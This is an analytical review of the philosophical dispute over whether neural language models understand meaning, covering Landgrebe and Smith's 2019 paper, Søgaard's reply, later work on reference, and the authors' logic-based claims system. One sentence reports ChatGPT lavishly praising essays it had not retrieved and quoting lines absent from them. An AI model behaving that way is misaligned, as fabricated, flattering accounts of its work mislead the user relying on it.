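# Landgrebe and Smith's "Making AI Meaningful Again" and the dispute over machine language understanding

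## The 2019 argument against purely statistical language models

*Making AI Meaningful Again*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, is a paper in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how computers process human language. The journal *Synthese* published it online in 2019 and in print in March 2021. Landgrebe and Smith argue that neural networks trained only on examples capture at most fragments of what sentences mean, and propose combining such networks with formal logic. Their main example is machine translation, then the best-known product of language AI. The paper does not discuss large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, which were only beginning to appear.

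Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who specializes in ontology. In philosophy, the word means the study of what kinds of things exist; in computing, an ontology is a formal, machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. Landgrebe founded Cognotekt, a German AI company that has supplied systems for insurance claims, real estate management and medical billing since 2013, according to the Portobello Bookshop's author page, *Jobst Landgrebe*. The University at Buffalo's staff page, *Jobst Landgrebe*, also lists a medical degree, a doctorate and a research post in philosophy. The paper recommends a kind of system that its authors had already built and put into commercial use, so they had a stake in its conclusion.

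Mitchell (2019) shared their worry. In February of that year, she wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* that AI systems had no grasp of the situations they dealt with, and that deeper networks and larger datasets alone were unlikely to give them one.

### Models that learn from examples alone

A spam filter is the simplest example of a stochastic model, which links inputs to outputs using probabilities estimated from data. To build the first spam filters, developers collected millions of emails that recipients had marked as spam or not spam. An algorithm uses these labeled emails to estimate how likely a new email is to be marked as spam.

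A neural network is a stochastic model in the form of a very long formula. It computes output numbers from input numbers, using millions of adjustable values called parameters. "Deep" means only that the calculation passes through many layers. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs come close to those in the training examples. Engineers first convert any text into lists of numbers called vectors.

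Landgrebe and Smith call the models they criticise "agnostic" because engineers build them without putting in any knowledge of the task or its subject. They concede that even choosing good examples brings in a little knowledge, as when the makers of a driving system prefer examples of driving by mature women to examples by teenage boys. They also concede that networks can beat people under some conditions, namely in narrow repetitive processes, in some searches for scientific patterns (one network found a link between patterns in the retina and the risk of heart disease), and in games such as Go. But they say that none of these conditions holds when the input is natural language.

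An ontology instead contains knowledge that people have written down. An ontology of military life might state that soldiers are persons, that persons have surnames, and that officers give orders to persons, not foodstuffs. A program can draw inferences from these statements without having seen thousands of examples.

### The argument from context

In a footnote, Landgrebe and Smith define meaning as "the relevance to the actions and thoughts that humans attribute to the stimuli" they encounter through the senses. An English speaker immediately finds meaning in a sentence that is a string of meaningless stimuli to someone who knows no English. Landgrebe and Smith therefore hold that people confer meaning, and they trace this ability to dispositions that evolution has built into the brain.

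By that definition a theorem prover attributes no meaning to anything either. The complaint against neural networks therefore has to be that they fail to *simulate* human interpretation, and this is how the authors mostly put it. The argument has five steps:

1. People interpret even a single sentence by drawing on context and prior knowledge. "In the beginning was the word" will seem strange to a reader who has never heard of the Bible.
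2. Some of that prior knowledge is innate. Infants sort the world into objects and kinds before they learn grammar.
3. Agnostic models have no such knowledge, and the vectors they work with discard the context of the sentence.
4. Training data cannot fill the gap, because nobody can enumerate all the possible contexts and mark them in the data in sufficient amounts.
5. So these models can simulate only small fragments of the semantics that underlies human language.

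Few people would dispute the first step. Landgrebe and Smith support the second with developmental psychology. Susan Carey and Fei Xu concluded from experiments on object recognition that infants have a system for tracking three-dimensional, bounded, coherent things, and that this system fails for figures that have fallen apart before. Work by Susan Gelman, Frank Keil and others suggests that children as young as three treat a thing's insides as relevant to what kind of thing it is. Landgrebe and Smith infer that a child could not learn a language without already distinguishing objects from processes and individuals from categories.

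The infant studies are decent evidence about children, but they don't support Landgrebe and Smith's further claim that it is naive to think a stochastic model could learn to make decisions without similar hardwiring. A child learns to talk from a modest amount of speech, and innate categories may well explain how. The studies don't show whether a learner with vastly more text could learn the same distinctions another way.

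The third step includes an inaccurate claim about the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Landgrebe and Smith describe one vector per sentence, but the Transformer gives each word or word piece its own vector.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Surely nobody can list every context in which a sentence might occur, but the conclusion follows only if a model needs such a list, that is, if it can handle a context only when its training data explicitly marked that context. Landgrebe and Smith hold something close to this. They write flatly that such a model "does not generalise", meaning that it fails on input unlike its training data. But how far a network can generalise to new contexts is an empirical question, and the answer varies between networks.

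### Seven limits

The authors back up the argument with a list of practical limits, three of which they attribute to stochastic models of every kind.

The first is the appetite for data. The Transformer had 213 million parameters, and they estimate that it would need billions of examples to be useful even for rough translation. Outside the internet giants, few organisations have data on that scale. The second is the need for a stable environment. If the relation between inputs and outputs shifts, the model goes wrong without alerting anyone, which is why spam filters need frequent retraining. Where the relation was never stable, as with geopolitical events and the price of oil, no good model is possible at all. (Rule-based systems do not generalise either, the authors admit, but they report their failures.)

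Third, the output is always approximate. A stochastic model gives the most probable answer, while many uses require the reliability of a well-qualified person. This is true by definition, so it proves less than Landgrebe and Smith want. They conclude that any success such a model has is "based on luck". Yet at the start of the paper they describe the probabilities in these models as measurable, and if a system has a measured error rate of one in a thousand, its correct answers are not due to luck.

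Landgrebe and Smith attribute four more limits to deep networks in particular. One is brittleness. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a faint overlay on a photograph, which would not trouble a person, could make a good image classifier mistake a flagpole for a labrador. Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio found in 2017 that such classifiers pick up surface regularities, such as the green grass behind a cow and the grey asphalt behind a car. Both results concern images, and Landgrebe and Smith remark that the same holds for language.

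Landgrebe and Smith also argue that purely statistical language models do not draw inferences from world knowledge. They compare "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" with "The cat caught the mouse because it was quick." A reader knows that "it" is the mouse in the first sentence and the cat in the second, because the reader knows about predators, prey and speed. The example isolates the problem well, but they report no test of any network on it, so it illustrates their claim without supporting it.

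Landgrebe and Smith also argue that networks cannot tell correlation from causation. A network can detect that smoking and lung cancer go together, but it cannot determine how they are related unless its annotated training text refers to that relation. This exception is broad, because ordinary text contains many explicit statements that smoking causes cancer. Their answer is that annotation would be expensive, since experts would have to annotate a separate body of text for every domain. That answer assumes that a network can learn causal statements only from text that experts have labelled for the purpose.

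The last limit is opacity. Engineers cannot tell why a network gave a particular output, which matters when a court has to decide who is liable.

### The evidence from translation

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Google researchers reported that the Transformer scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure that runs from 0 to 100. This beat the best earlier systems by more than two points. The English-to-French score was 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the body of the paper. Landgrebe and Smith call these scores low. No system can reach 100, because a sentence has several good translations, but they say that 75 to 85 "could be achieved in theory" and would match an average bilingual speaker.

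They give no source for that range, and the researchers who devised the measure had published figures that point the other way. BLEU compares a translation with one or more reference translations made by people. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share $p_n$ of the candidate's sequences that also occur in a reference, with a cap so that repeating a word does not pay. It then combines the four shares:

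$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

The factor $BP$ lowers the score of translations that are too short. A good translation also scores low if its words differ from those in the reference translations. In *BLEU*, the 2002 paper that introduced the measure, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues scored a human translator on about 500 sentences of Chinese news. On a scale from 0 to 1, the translator scored 0.347 against four references and 0.257 against two.

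These numbers remove the basis for calling 28.4 a poor score, but they do not show that the Transformer translated as well as a person. The languages and texts differ, and Papineni and colleagues warned against even rough comparisons between tests with different numbers of references. BLEU is also poorly suited to questions about meaning. *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* gives cases in which a higher score brought no better translation, and others in which translations improved noticeably without a higher score.

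The individual mistakes are better evidence than the scores. On 7 January 2019 Landgrebe and Smith gave Google Translate a German sentence meaning "We ordered Mehl to run", where Mehl is a soldier's surname. *Mehl* is also German for "flour", and the output was "We have ordered flour to run", which no one who understood the sentence would write. Landgrebe and Smith themselves attribute the error to training data with too few examples of the military habit of using surnames without a title. If they are right, more data might have prevented it.

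Landgrebe and Smith borrow another example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked the same program to translate "his car and her car" into French. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program translated both halves as *sa voiture* and lost the contrast that was the point of the sentence. A human translator would have noticed and found a way to preserve it. This failure is the more telling of the two because nothing in the mapping from English words to French words indicates that anything is missing.

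### The question "did?"

The most striking example comes from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave a reading-comprehension model a short passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. The researchers then deleted words that mattered little to the model's prediction from the question, one at a time, for as long as the answer stayed the same. When only the word "did" remained, the model still answered correctly, and its confidence had risen to 0.91.

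The same thing happened across three tasks, where questions and sentences could often be cut to one or two words before the model's prediction changed. People scored about 81 out of 100 with the full reading questions and about 32 with the shortened ones. They had almost no preference between the shortened versions and versions cut at random.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such networks "cannot be modeling the semantics" that extracting information from text requires. The experiment does show that a correct answer from this model was poor evidence that it had used the question, which is a serious problem for anyone who took test scores of the time as proof of understanding. But Feng and colleagues attributed the result to overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to be unsure about nonsense. When the researchers trained them further to spread probability more evenly across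 possible answers to the shortened inputs, the average length to which reading questions could be cut without changing the model's answer rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, and accuracy on ordinary questions held steady. Since a change in training partly corrected the defect, it is hard to present it as a limit in principle.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite two smaller examples. A prize-winning 2017 system for extracting facts from text scored only 0.52 out of 1, and in 2018 Facebook's filter flagged part of the United States Declaration of Independence as hate speech.

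### What Chen and colleagues proved

Landgrebe and Smith say that Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved, in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, that deep networks do not in general compute a valid probability distribution, which every valid stochastic model must do. Without this ability, they write, "there can be no computational representation of semantics". If that were right, their argument would no longer depend on examples.

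The theorem concerns recurrent networks, which process a text one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each one. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including a special one that ends the text. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities assigned to its successive symbols, including the end symbol. Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1.

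It may seem that they must, but they need not. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give a toy example. At each step a model writes "a" with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes "b"; once it has written a "b" it goes on writing "b" for ever. The finite strings it can produce are runs of "a", and their probabilities sum to

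$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.7} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The other two thirds belong to texts that never end.

Chen and colleagues built a recurrent network with the same fault. Its probability of stopping shrinks so fast as the text grows that finite strings receive less than 15% of the total probability. They also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this type, whether it is consistent. Their proof constructs a network that simulates a computer program and is consistent exactly when the program halts, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt. Chen and colleagues also showed that ordinary training on a finite text can leave a two-layer network inconsistent. The usual training methods for probabilistic context-free grammars, the older rule-based models that Landgrebe and Smith use for comparison, guarantee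 consistency.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that these networks lack some convenient mathematical properties of older formalisms, but their conclusion about semantics does not follow from inconsistency. A model is inconsistent in this sense if it may never stop generating text. Chen and colleagues say nothing about what sentences mean, and they point out in a footnote that some probabilistic context-free grammars are inconsistent too. Landgrebe and Smith also regard formal ontologies as the best available computational representation of semantics. Ontologies assign no probabilities to strings, so Landgrebe and Smith cannot also hold that such a representation requires a valid probability distribution over strings.

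The theorem covers only recurrent networks, so it does not apply to the Transformer, the network Landgrebe and Smith criticise most. Du and colleagues proved that language models built on the Transformer are always consistent (their word is "tight"). *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling (2023)* explains that the vectors inside a Transformer of fixed depth stay within a bounded region however long the text gets, so the probability of stopping never falls below a fixed positive number $\epsilon$. The chance that the text has not ended after $n$ steps is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. This proof came three years after the *Synthese* paper, but the title of the work that Landgrebe and Smith cited already stated the restriction to recurrent networks.

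Landgrebe and Smith made this passage worse when they revised it. Their draft dated 9 January 2019 said that Chen and colleagues "prove" the defect and cited Feng's experiment as a separate finding. The *Synthese* version says the defect is proved "mathematically" and introduces the experiment with "Thus", which wrongly implies that a reading model's insensitivity to its question follows from a theorem about infinite strings.

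### How much the authors claim

Other revisions made the claims more cautious. In the January draft, neural networks had "even more severe" limitations than traditional logic-based AI, which became "no less severe" in the final text. The words that networks rely on made no sense to people "in most cases" in the draft, but only "often" in the final text.

The firmest conclusion in the paper is that the listed problems "rule out entirely the use of machine learning algorithms alone" in mission-critical systems, such as those that drive cars or run nuclear power stations and intensive care units. This conclusion rests on brittleness, silent failure and opacity, not on the theorem or the definition of meaning, and it was sensible advice to an engineer in 2019. But the paper does not justify the word "entirely", because whether a system is fit for an intensive care unit depends on how often it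 fails and how often the alternative fails, and Landgrebe and Smith compare no failure rates for any of these uses. Earlier in the paper, they had listed highway driving in near-average weather among the things neural networks would soon manage.

Landgrebe and Smith leave more open about language than their tone suggests. They write that little effort had gone into engineering prior knowledge into networks, "if indeed this is possible at all", but they offer no proof that it is impossible. They did not claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible until their 2022 book. Most of their statements in the 2019 paper concern the applications of the day and the computers that ran them.

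"Making AI Meaningful Again" also doesn't settle what would count as putting knowledge into a model. A network might first learn from a huge amount of general text and then be trained to translate or to answer letters. Its engineers have written no facts into it, so in one sense it is still agnostic. But it starts the second task with what it learned from the general text, and Landgrebe and Smith had objected that such models start with no knowledge.

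## Søgaard's reply and whether language models can grasp meaning

In 2022 the computer scientist Anders Søgaard replied to Landgrebe and Smith in *Synthese*. He argued that they had misdescribed the Transformer, and that networks of this type can learn what words mean, including what they refer to in the world. Søgaard is right about the Transformer, but his argument about meaning is more interesting and more doubtful.

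### How a Transformer uses context

Landgrebe and Smith attributed their supposed sentence vector of 1,024 numbers to a method called byte-pair encoding. They said it loses the relations between the words and the context.

*Attention Is All You Need* describes a different procedure. Byte-pair encoding splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces no vectors. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together until it reaches a fixed size, which was about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Landgrebe and Smith probably took the number 1,024 from the paper's larger model, where it is the length of each token's vector. If each word of "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" is one token, the network begins with nine vectors, or 9,216 numbers, and it begins with more for a longer sentence.

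To each vector the network adds another that marks the token's position. Without it, "the cat caught the mouse" and "the mouse caught the cat" would be the same input. The vectors then pass through six layers, and in each layer an operation called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from the others. From each vector the network computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. It scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The higher the score, the more the second token's value contributes to the first token's new vector. With all the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

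$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Take an example with invented numbers. Suppose that "it" draws only on "cat" and "mouse", with scores of 1 and 3. The weight of "mouse" is then

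$$\frac{e^3}{e^1+e^3} \approx 0.88$$

and "cat" gets the remaining 0.12, so the new vector for "it" comes mostly from "mouse". If the sentence ended in "quick", the weights ought to be the other way round. One layer cannot achieve that, since "it", "cat" and "mouse" start with the same vectors in both sentences. But an earlier layer can mix information from "slow" or "quick" into the vector for "it", and this changes its query in the next layer. (Models that write from left to right let a token draw only on earlier ones, so there the adjustment has to happen at "slow" or later.)

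The larger model runs sixteen such operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The Google researchers published an example in which two heads in the fifth layer seem to connect the word "its" with what it refers to. They chose the example to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't measure how often the mechanism works.

So the Transformer was designed to model the relations between the words in its input, and does not discard them. Landgrebe and Smith were right, as Søgaard grants, that this particular system could not use the previous sentence, because it learned from isolated pairs of sentences. That was a choice of training data, and the same design accepts longer texts. Someone could accept every step above and still deny that using context in this way amounts to understanding, because a weight of 0.88 is a number in a calculation.

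### From relations between words to things in the world

Søgaard borrows the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns relations between expressions, such as synonymy, contrast and entailment, while referential semantics concerns the relation between expressions and what they stand for. Someone who has only read about elms and beeches may know that both are trees that lose their leaves but be unable to point to either.

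The case that language models have inferential semantics is fairly easy to make. Landgrebe and Smith called the network's vector space "merely morpho-syntactical", meaning that it encodes only the forms of words and how they combine. Søgaard points out that "I just ate an apple" and "I never painted a lion" have much the same grammar. A network that encoded only grammar could not sort them by topic or translate them, but Transformers do both well.

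Søgaard's argument for referential semantics in language models has two premises. The first is that the models arrange words in nearly the same pattern in which brains, the senses or physical space arrange the corresponding things. The second is that a program can line up two nearly identical patterns with few or no labelled examples. He concludes that a program can link a model's words to things.

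Why would a model trained on text have such a pattern? Søgaard's answer is that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together. People who talk about a hiking trip mention mountains, trails and camping, so those words end up close to one another in the model. Its vectors also support analogies. Take the vector for "Germany", subtract "Berlin", add "Copenhagen", and the nearest word will usually be "Denmark". (Søgaard's own text has Berlin and Germany the wrong way round.)

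Søgaard imagines a radio with a language model and a camera that sees a single pixel. The radio receives talk programmes that are never synchronised with what the camera sees, so it cannot learn "red" by hearing the word while seeing the colour. But it can work out from the talk which colour words are used in similar ways, and from the camera which colours are similar. In an invented example, red and orange are 2 apart, orange and blue 4, and red and blue 5, both as words and as colours. Only one pairing of words with colours preserves all three distances. If all three were equally far apart, every pairing would fit equally well, and Søgaard accepts that his method fails for such symmetrical arrangements.

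Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, object that Søgaard attributes a will to the radio by describing it as wanting to learn. The objection is weak, because an algorithm without wishes would do the same job by minimising the mismatch between two sets of distances.

A better objection is that the argument, if it works, shows only that a system could connect words to colours once somebody has added a camera and a matching procedure. It does not show that a language model without them already refers to anything. Even so, that result would count against the view that such networks can never have referential semantics.

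### How well the patterns match

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, carried out something close to the radio experiment. They took a range of vision and language models and tried to pair the vectors of one kind with those of the other, with no examples of which images go with which words. They treated this as a quadratic assignment problem. In its simplest form, if $A_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in one space and $B$ holds the distances in the other, the task is to find the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

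$$\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

Two sets of ten items can be matched one-to-one in 3,628,800 ways, so the search is hard. Schnaus and colleagues found that matching succeeded in many cases on four datasets. They also built an image classifier that used no labelled pairs of images and text and did better than a trivial guess. These results are good evidence against the view that text-trained vectors contain only grammar. But they also developed a way to select sets of items for which a match is very likely, so their successes don't show that matching would work for a whole vocabulary.

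Other recent results cast doubt on the near-identity of the patterns. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. For their main measure, they took 1,024 pairs of images and texts, found the $k$ nearest images and the $k$ nearest texts for each pair, and checked how far the two lists of neighbours agreed. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this measure captures only coarse structure. When they enlarged the dataset, agreement collapsed unless $k$ grew in proportion. If $k$ is 10 among 1,024 items, the same proportion of a million items is nearly 10,000 neighbours, and two models that agree on so large a neighbourhood may agree on little more than that a picture shows an animal. Koepke and colleagues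 also found that agreement rises as language models get stronger, but levels off for recent ones.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the agreement could arise by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that a model's size alone can inflate similarity scores. After they corrected for this with randomly shuffled data, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with scale, but measures of shared neighbours still rose. As models grew, they agreed more on which items are close to each other, but not on how close.

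Søgaard's argument requires matching distances, not just shared neighbours in many cases, because the distances single out one pairing among millions. His premise therefore seems to hold only roughly and in some cases. That may be enough to rebut the claim he was arguing against, that Transformers have no referential semantics at all, but it falls well short of a general method for attaching words to things.

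Another philosophical objection is that matching something is not the same as referring to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without some further criterion for what a representation is about, agreement between models may be mistaken for representation of the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make a related point using the logical word "and". A table that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 describes "and", but it also describes an electrical switch, so the structure alone does not determine what it represents. They direct this argument at a different defence of language models but say in a footnote that it applies to Søgaard too. It is weaker against the radio, whose camera is in causal contact with colours, but it is a serious problem for a model that has only text.

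### Whether understanding requires awareness

In the 2019 paper, meaning is the relevance that people attribute to what they sense. Søgaard takes this to mean that a machine's words must be connected to the world and that the machine must be aware of the connection. He rejects the second requirement because people often process language without awareness. In one experiment he cites, people were faster and more accurate at deciding whether a string of letters was a word after a related word had flashed up too briefly for them to notice it. He compares this with driving to work deep in thought and remembering nothing of the route.

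These cases show that a person doesn't have to be aware of each act of understanding. They don't show that something that has never been aware of anything could understand, because everyone in the experiments was a conscious speaker who had learned the language in the ordinary way.

### The answer of 2023

Landgrebe and Smith replied that Søgaard confuses language as people use it with the inert strings of symbols stored on a hard drive or a library shelf. Someone who writes "the bridge is out" wants to stop a driver. The written sentence preserves only a trace of that intention, the order of the words. A model fits a probability distribution to billions of such traces, and its output becomes meaningful when a person interprets it. On this view, the relations between words that Søgaard calls inferential semantics exist because people used the words to talk about reality, and in a machine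 that is cut off from that use, "inferential semantics is just syntax".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give probably the strongest version of this idea, though they use it for a different purpose. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings, and that all the statistics of the text were the same. The network would still end up with the same parameters and give the same outputs.

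But it is hard to change what words mean and keep the statistics the same. English speakers write "the ice melted in the sun" far more often than "the ice melted in the freezer" because that is how ice behaves. If "ice" meant bread, the same texts would be mostly false, unless bread melted too. The statistics of a text therefore carry information about the world. They cannot rule out every artificial reinterpretation in which all the words change meaning together. People rule those out partly by seeing and touching ice.

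The image of the trace also does not show, on its own, that machines cannot interpret text. A human reader starts from the same inert string and recovers its meaning, so any obstacle for a machine must lie in what the reader brings, not in the string. Landgrebe and Smith say that readers bring intention and consciousness, and they cite their 2022 book for the claim that no machine can have these. Without the argument in that book, their reply does not establish that machines cannot interpret text.

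Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they say that a system can have a semantics without understanding. A theorem prover works with formulas that have an exact semantics, and nobody thinks it understands them. This also weakens another of Søgaard's arguments. Under idealised assumptions, such as unlimited numerical precision, a Transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can. So if the rule-based system that Landgrebe and Smith recommended in 2019 understood language, some Transformer would understand it too. The argument shows only that such a Transformer exists, not that training would find it, and it assumes that understanding depends only on the computation. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that neither system understands, but then they can no longer recommend their own system on the ground that it understands and the others don't.

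In the reply, Landgrebe and Smith also depart from their 2019 paper without saying so. They now write that the Transformer relates positions within a sequence and takes account of its structure, and that models can encode synonymy, family relationships and groups such as tree species. They no longer describe a single lossy vector. They also say that translation needs no semantics, although in 2019 they had attributed the shallowness of machine translation to a lack of "semantic dimensions". If translation needs no semantics, bad translations are not evidence that semantics is missing.

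The dispute is largely about the definition of "understanding". Søgaard holds that a system understands a language to the degree that it has inferential and referential semantics. He admits that a network of fixed size cannot capture exactly what "most" means for sets of any size, but compares such a network to a fourteen-year-old who speaks good Italian and gets muddled when the sets are large. Landgrebe and Smith call such definitions substitutes, and compare using them to defining flying as moving in the air and then jumping up and down. They reserve "understanding" for conscious beings with intentions.

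The choice of definition determines what could count as evidence. Experiments like the blind matching of images and words can test Søgaard's claim but not Landgrebe and Smith's. Landgrebe and Smith count even synonymy inside a machine as syntax, so no translation, however good, could prove them wrong. Their position is coherent, and some philosophers share it. But it no longer predicts what language models will fail to do, and those predictions made the 2019 paper useful to engineers.

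### Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

In a related debate about whether the sentences themselves have meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because a sentence has a literal meaning only if its producer has suitable intentions and language models have none. In their central example, a woman named Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." They think most people would say that Sita said something false, although the sentence is true if "bat" means the equipment. They conclude that her intention fixed the word's meaning. On their view, nothing fixes the meaning when a chatbot writes the same sentence, and readers supply an "ersatz meaning", as they might for words that an ant happened to trace in the sand.

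Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only modest intentions. A speaker need not think about conventions, as long as she has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and one of them explains her choice of words. They deny even this to language models, partly because the letters "bat" always receive the same vector. That is true only of the initial vector, which self-attention then changes according to the surrounding words, so the mistake resembles the one Søgaard found in the 2019 paper. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training separates two senses of "racket". It pushes some occurrences towards a vector that predicts "tennis" and "serve", and others towards one that predicts "din" and "banging". They cite experiments in which networks distinguished fine-grained senses of words. If such a vector leads a model to write one continuation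 rather than another, it comes close to the kind of intention Hattiangadi and Schoubye require. They can still reply that the vector is not *about* rackets, but their argument then rests on reference instead of ambiguity.

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful speech requires intentions, even in people. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false and would be marked wrong in a quiz, although the speaker never intended to talk about rats. Stone and Stojnić argue that the meaning depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and on that word's history of use. A language model also selects words it learned from people's use of them, so on this view its sentences have their ordinary meanings. They compare the model to a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to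 follow the rules.

The slip is a better test than the bat example, where Sita's intention matches the word she selected and either theory explains the verdict. In the slip, the intention and the word differ, and the verdict matches the word. A defender of intentions could answer that the slip gets its meaning from a community whose members normally do have intentions, but Stone and Stojnić can say the same of a chatbot's sentences.

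They also argue that critics who call a chatbot's statements false are assuming that those statements have meaning. In 2025, for example, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It lavishly praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines that were not in them.

It is less clear how far the argument extends to reference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano because a chain of use leads back to him through the training text. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept something like this for names and a few similar terms. They doubt that it works for "democracy", or for "here", since a language model has no obvious location. Stone and Stojnić believe that the rules of discourse can determine what words refer to in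 many such cases, without a speaker's intentions. Their evidence mostly concerns pronouns with an antecedent in the text, which are easier to explain this way than "here".

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, their view gives Søgaard little support. Their standard for meaning is so low that a program that only stitched together and paraphrased passages from other texts would meet it, and they take no position on whether a chatbot itself means what its sentences mean. Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up the claim that a written sentence is mere syntax until somebody reads it, but they could still claim that the machine that wrote it understands nothing.

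## The proposed hybrid of logic and statistics, and how both approaches have fared

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith proposed a remedy that combines statistics with logic rather than returning to purely logical AI. In their design, neural networks correct and parse a text, and a theorem prover works out what follows from it.

Landgrebe and Smith use the work of Patrick Hayes, an early AI researcher, to explain why logic alone failed. Hayes wanted to write down the "naive physics" that lets people find their way around the physical world. He estimated that this would take about 10,000 predicates, which he wanted to define by axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". But no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. A machine that has to reason in real time needs a logic for which such an algorithm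 exists, and those logics are much less expressive. The Web Ontology Language (OWL), a common choice, easily handles relations between two things, such as "Anna is Ben's sister", but not relations among three, such as "Anna sold Ben the car". It also handles data that change over time poorly.

Landgrebe and Smith avoid this trade-off by giving up the guarantee. They use separate logics for basic statements, for time, and for what people seek or believe. If a proof takes too long, the program stops it and hands the case to a person. That is acceptable for an insurance bill, which can wait, but it would not have served Hayes's purpose. The hybrid therefore depends on a narrow task, and Landgrebe and Smith say that each system covers one domain and does not aim at general AI.

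### From text to formulae

The whole process can be written in one line:

$$\text{text} \rightsquigarrow \Gamma \curvearrowright \Delta \vdash \varphi_i, \quad \varphi_i \in \Omega$$

After the networks have corrected the text and tagged its grammar, a chain of algorithms translates it into $\Gamma$, a set of formulae in a very rich logic where predicates can apply to other predicates and a formula can mention things that may not exist. No theorem prover can find every valid proof in this logic, so a second step rewrites $\Gamma$ as $\Delta$, in weaker logics that have complete proof methods, and takes background knowledge, such as which events follow which, from ontologies. The prover then tests whether $\Delta$ entails any formula $\varphi_i$ in $\Omega$, a set that people write by hand, once, for a single type of text such as repair bills. A formula in $\Omega$ can follow only if the text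 matches the type and context the system was built for.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the notation with "John's father did not return. Now John is searching for him." In their March 2019 preprint, this becomes a formula of five terms joined by "and". Two terms identify $x$ as a father and $y$ as John. The term $mod(x,y)$ represents the possessive, that the father is John's. The term $\neg Return_p(x)$ means that the father did not return, with the subscript $p$ marking the past tense. The last term, $Searches_i(x,y)$, represents the search, and its subscript $i$ marks "searches" as intensional. A person can search for someone who is dead or never existed, so the program must not infer that there is anyone to find. The program adds this mark because, according to the previous sentence, the father did not return. The mark can then trigger a search of the later text for a sentence in which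 John finds him.

The example also shows that the difficulty lies in the first arrow, the translation of the text into $\Gamma$. The formula already treats "him" as the father, but Landgrebe and Smith do not explain how the program worked that out, although they had faulted neural networks for being unable to resolve pronouns. The last term also seems to be the wrong way round, since on the usual reading $Searches_i(x,y)$ has the father searching for John. A theorem prover would accept either version, because both are well formed. It can check what follows from a formula, but not whether the formula matches the sentence. The translation algorithms are proprietary, but Landgrebe and Smith say that they use a dictionary of words and word parts, with rules about such things as whether a verb takes an object.

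### The claims system

Landgrebe and Smith's evidence that the design works is a program at carexpert, a German company that checks insurance claims. It processes about 70,000 bills for car glass repairs a year, worth more than €50 million. The program identifies the type of damage, such as a broken rear window, finds the standard repair instructions for it, and compares the bill with them line by line. A line $p$ in the bill matches a line $q$ in the instructions if each entails the other ($p \vdash q$ and $q \vdash p$). The program deducts any line of the bill that has no match and writes out the reason.

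According to Landgrebe and Smith, a car mechanics expert needs 7 to 10 minutes per bill, while the program needs 250 milliseconds. At those rates, a year's bills would take experts at least 8,000 hours and the program about five hours. They report that the program's error rate is below 0.3%, measured against the judgment of a group of experts, and that the best human error rate is 0.5%.

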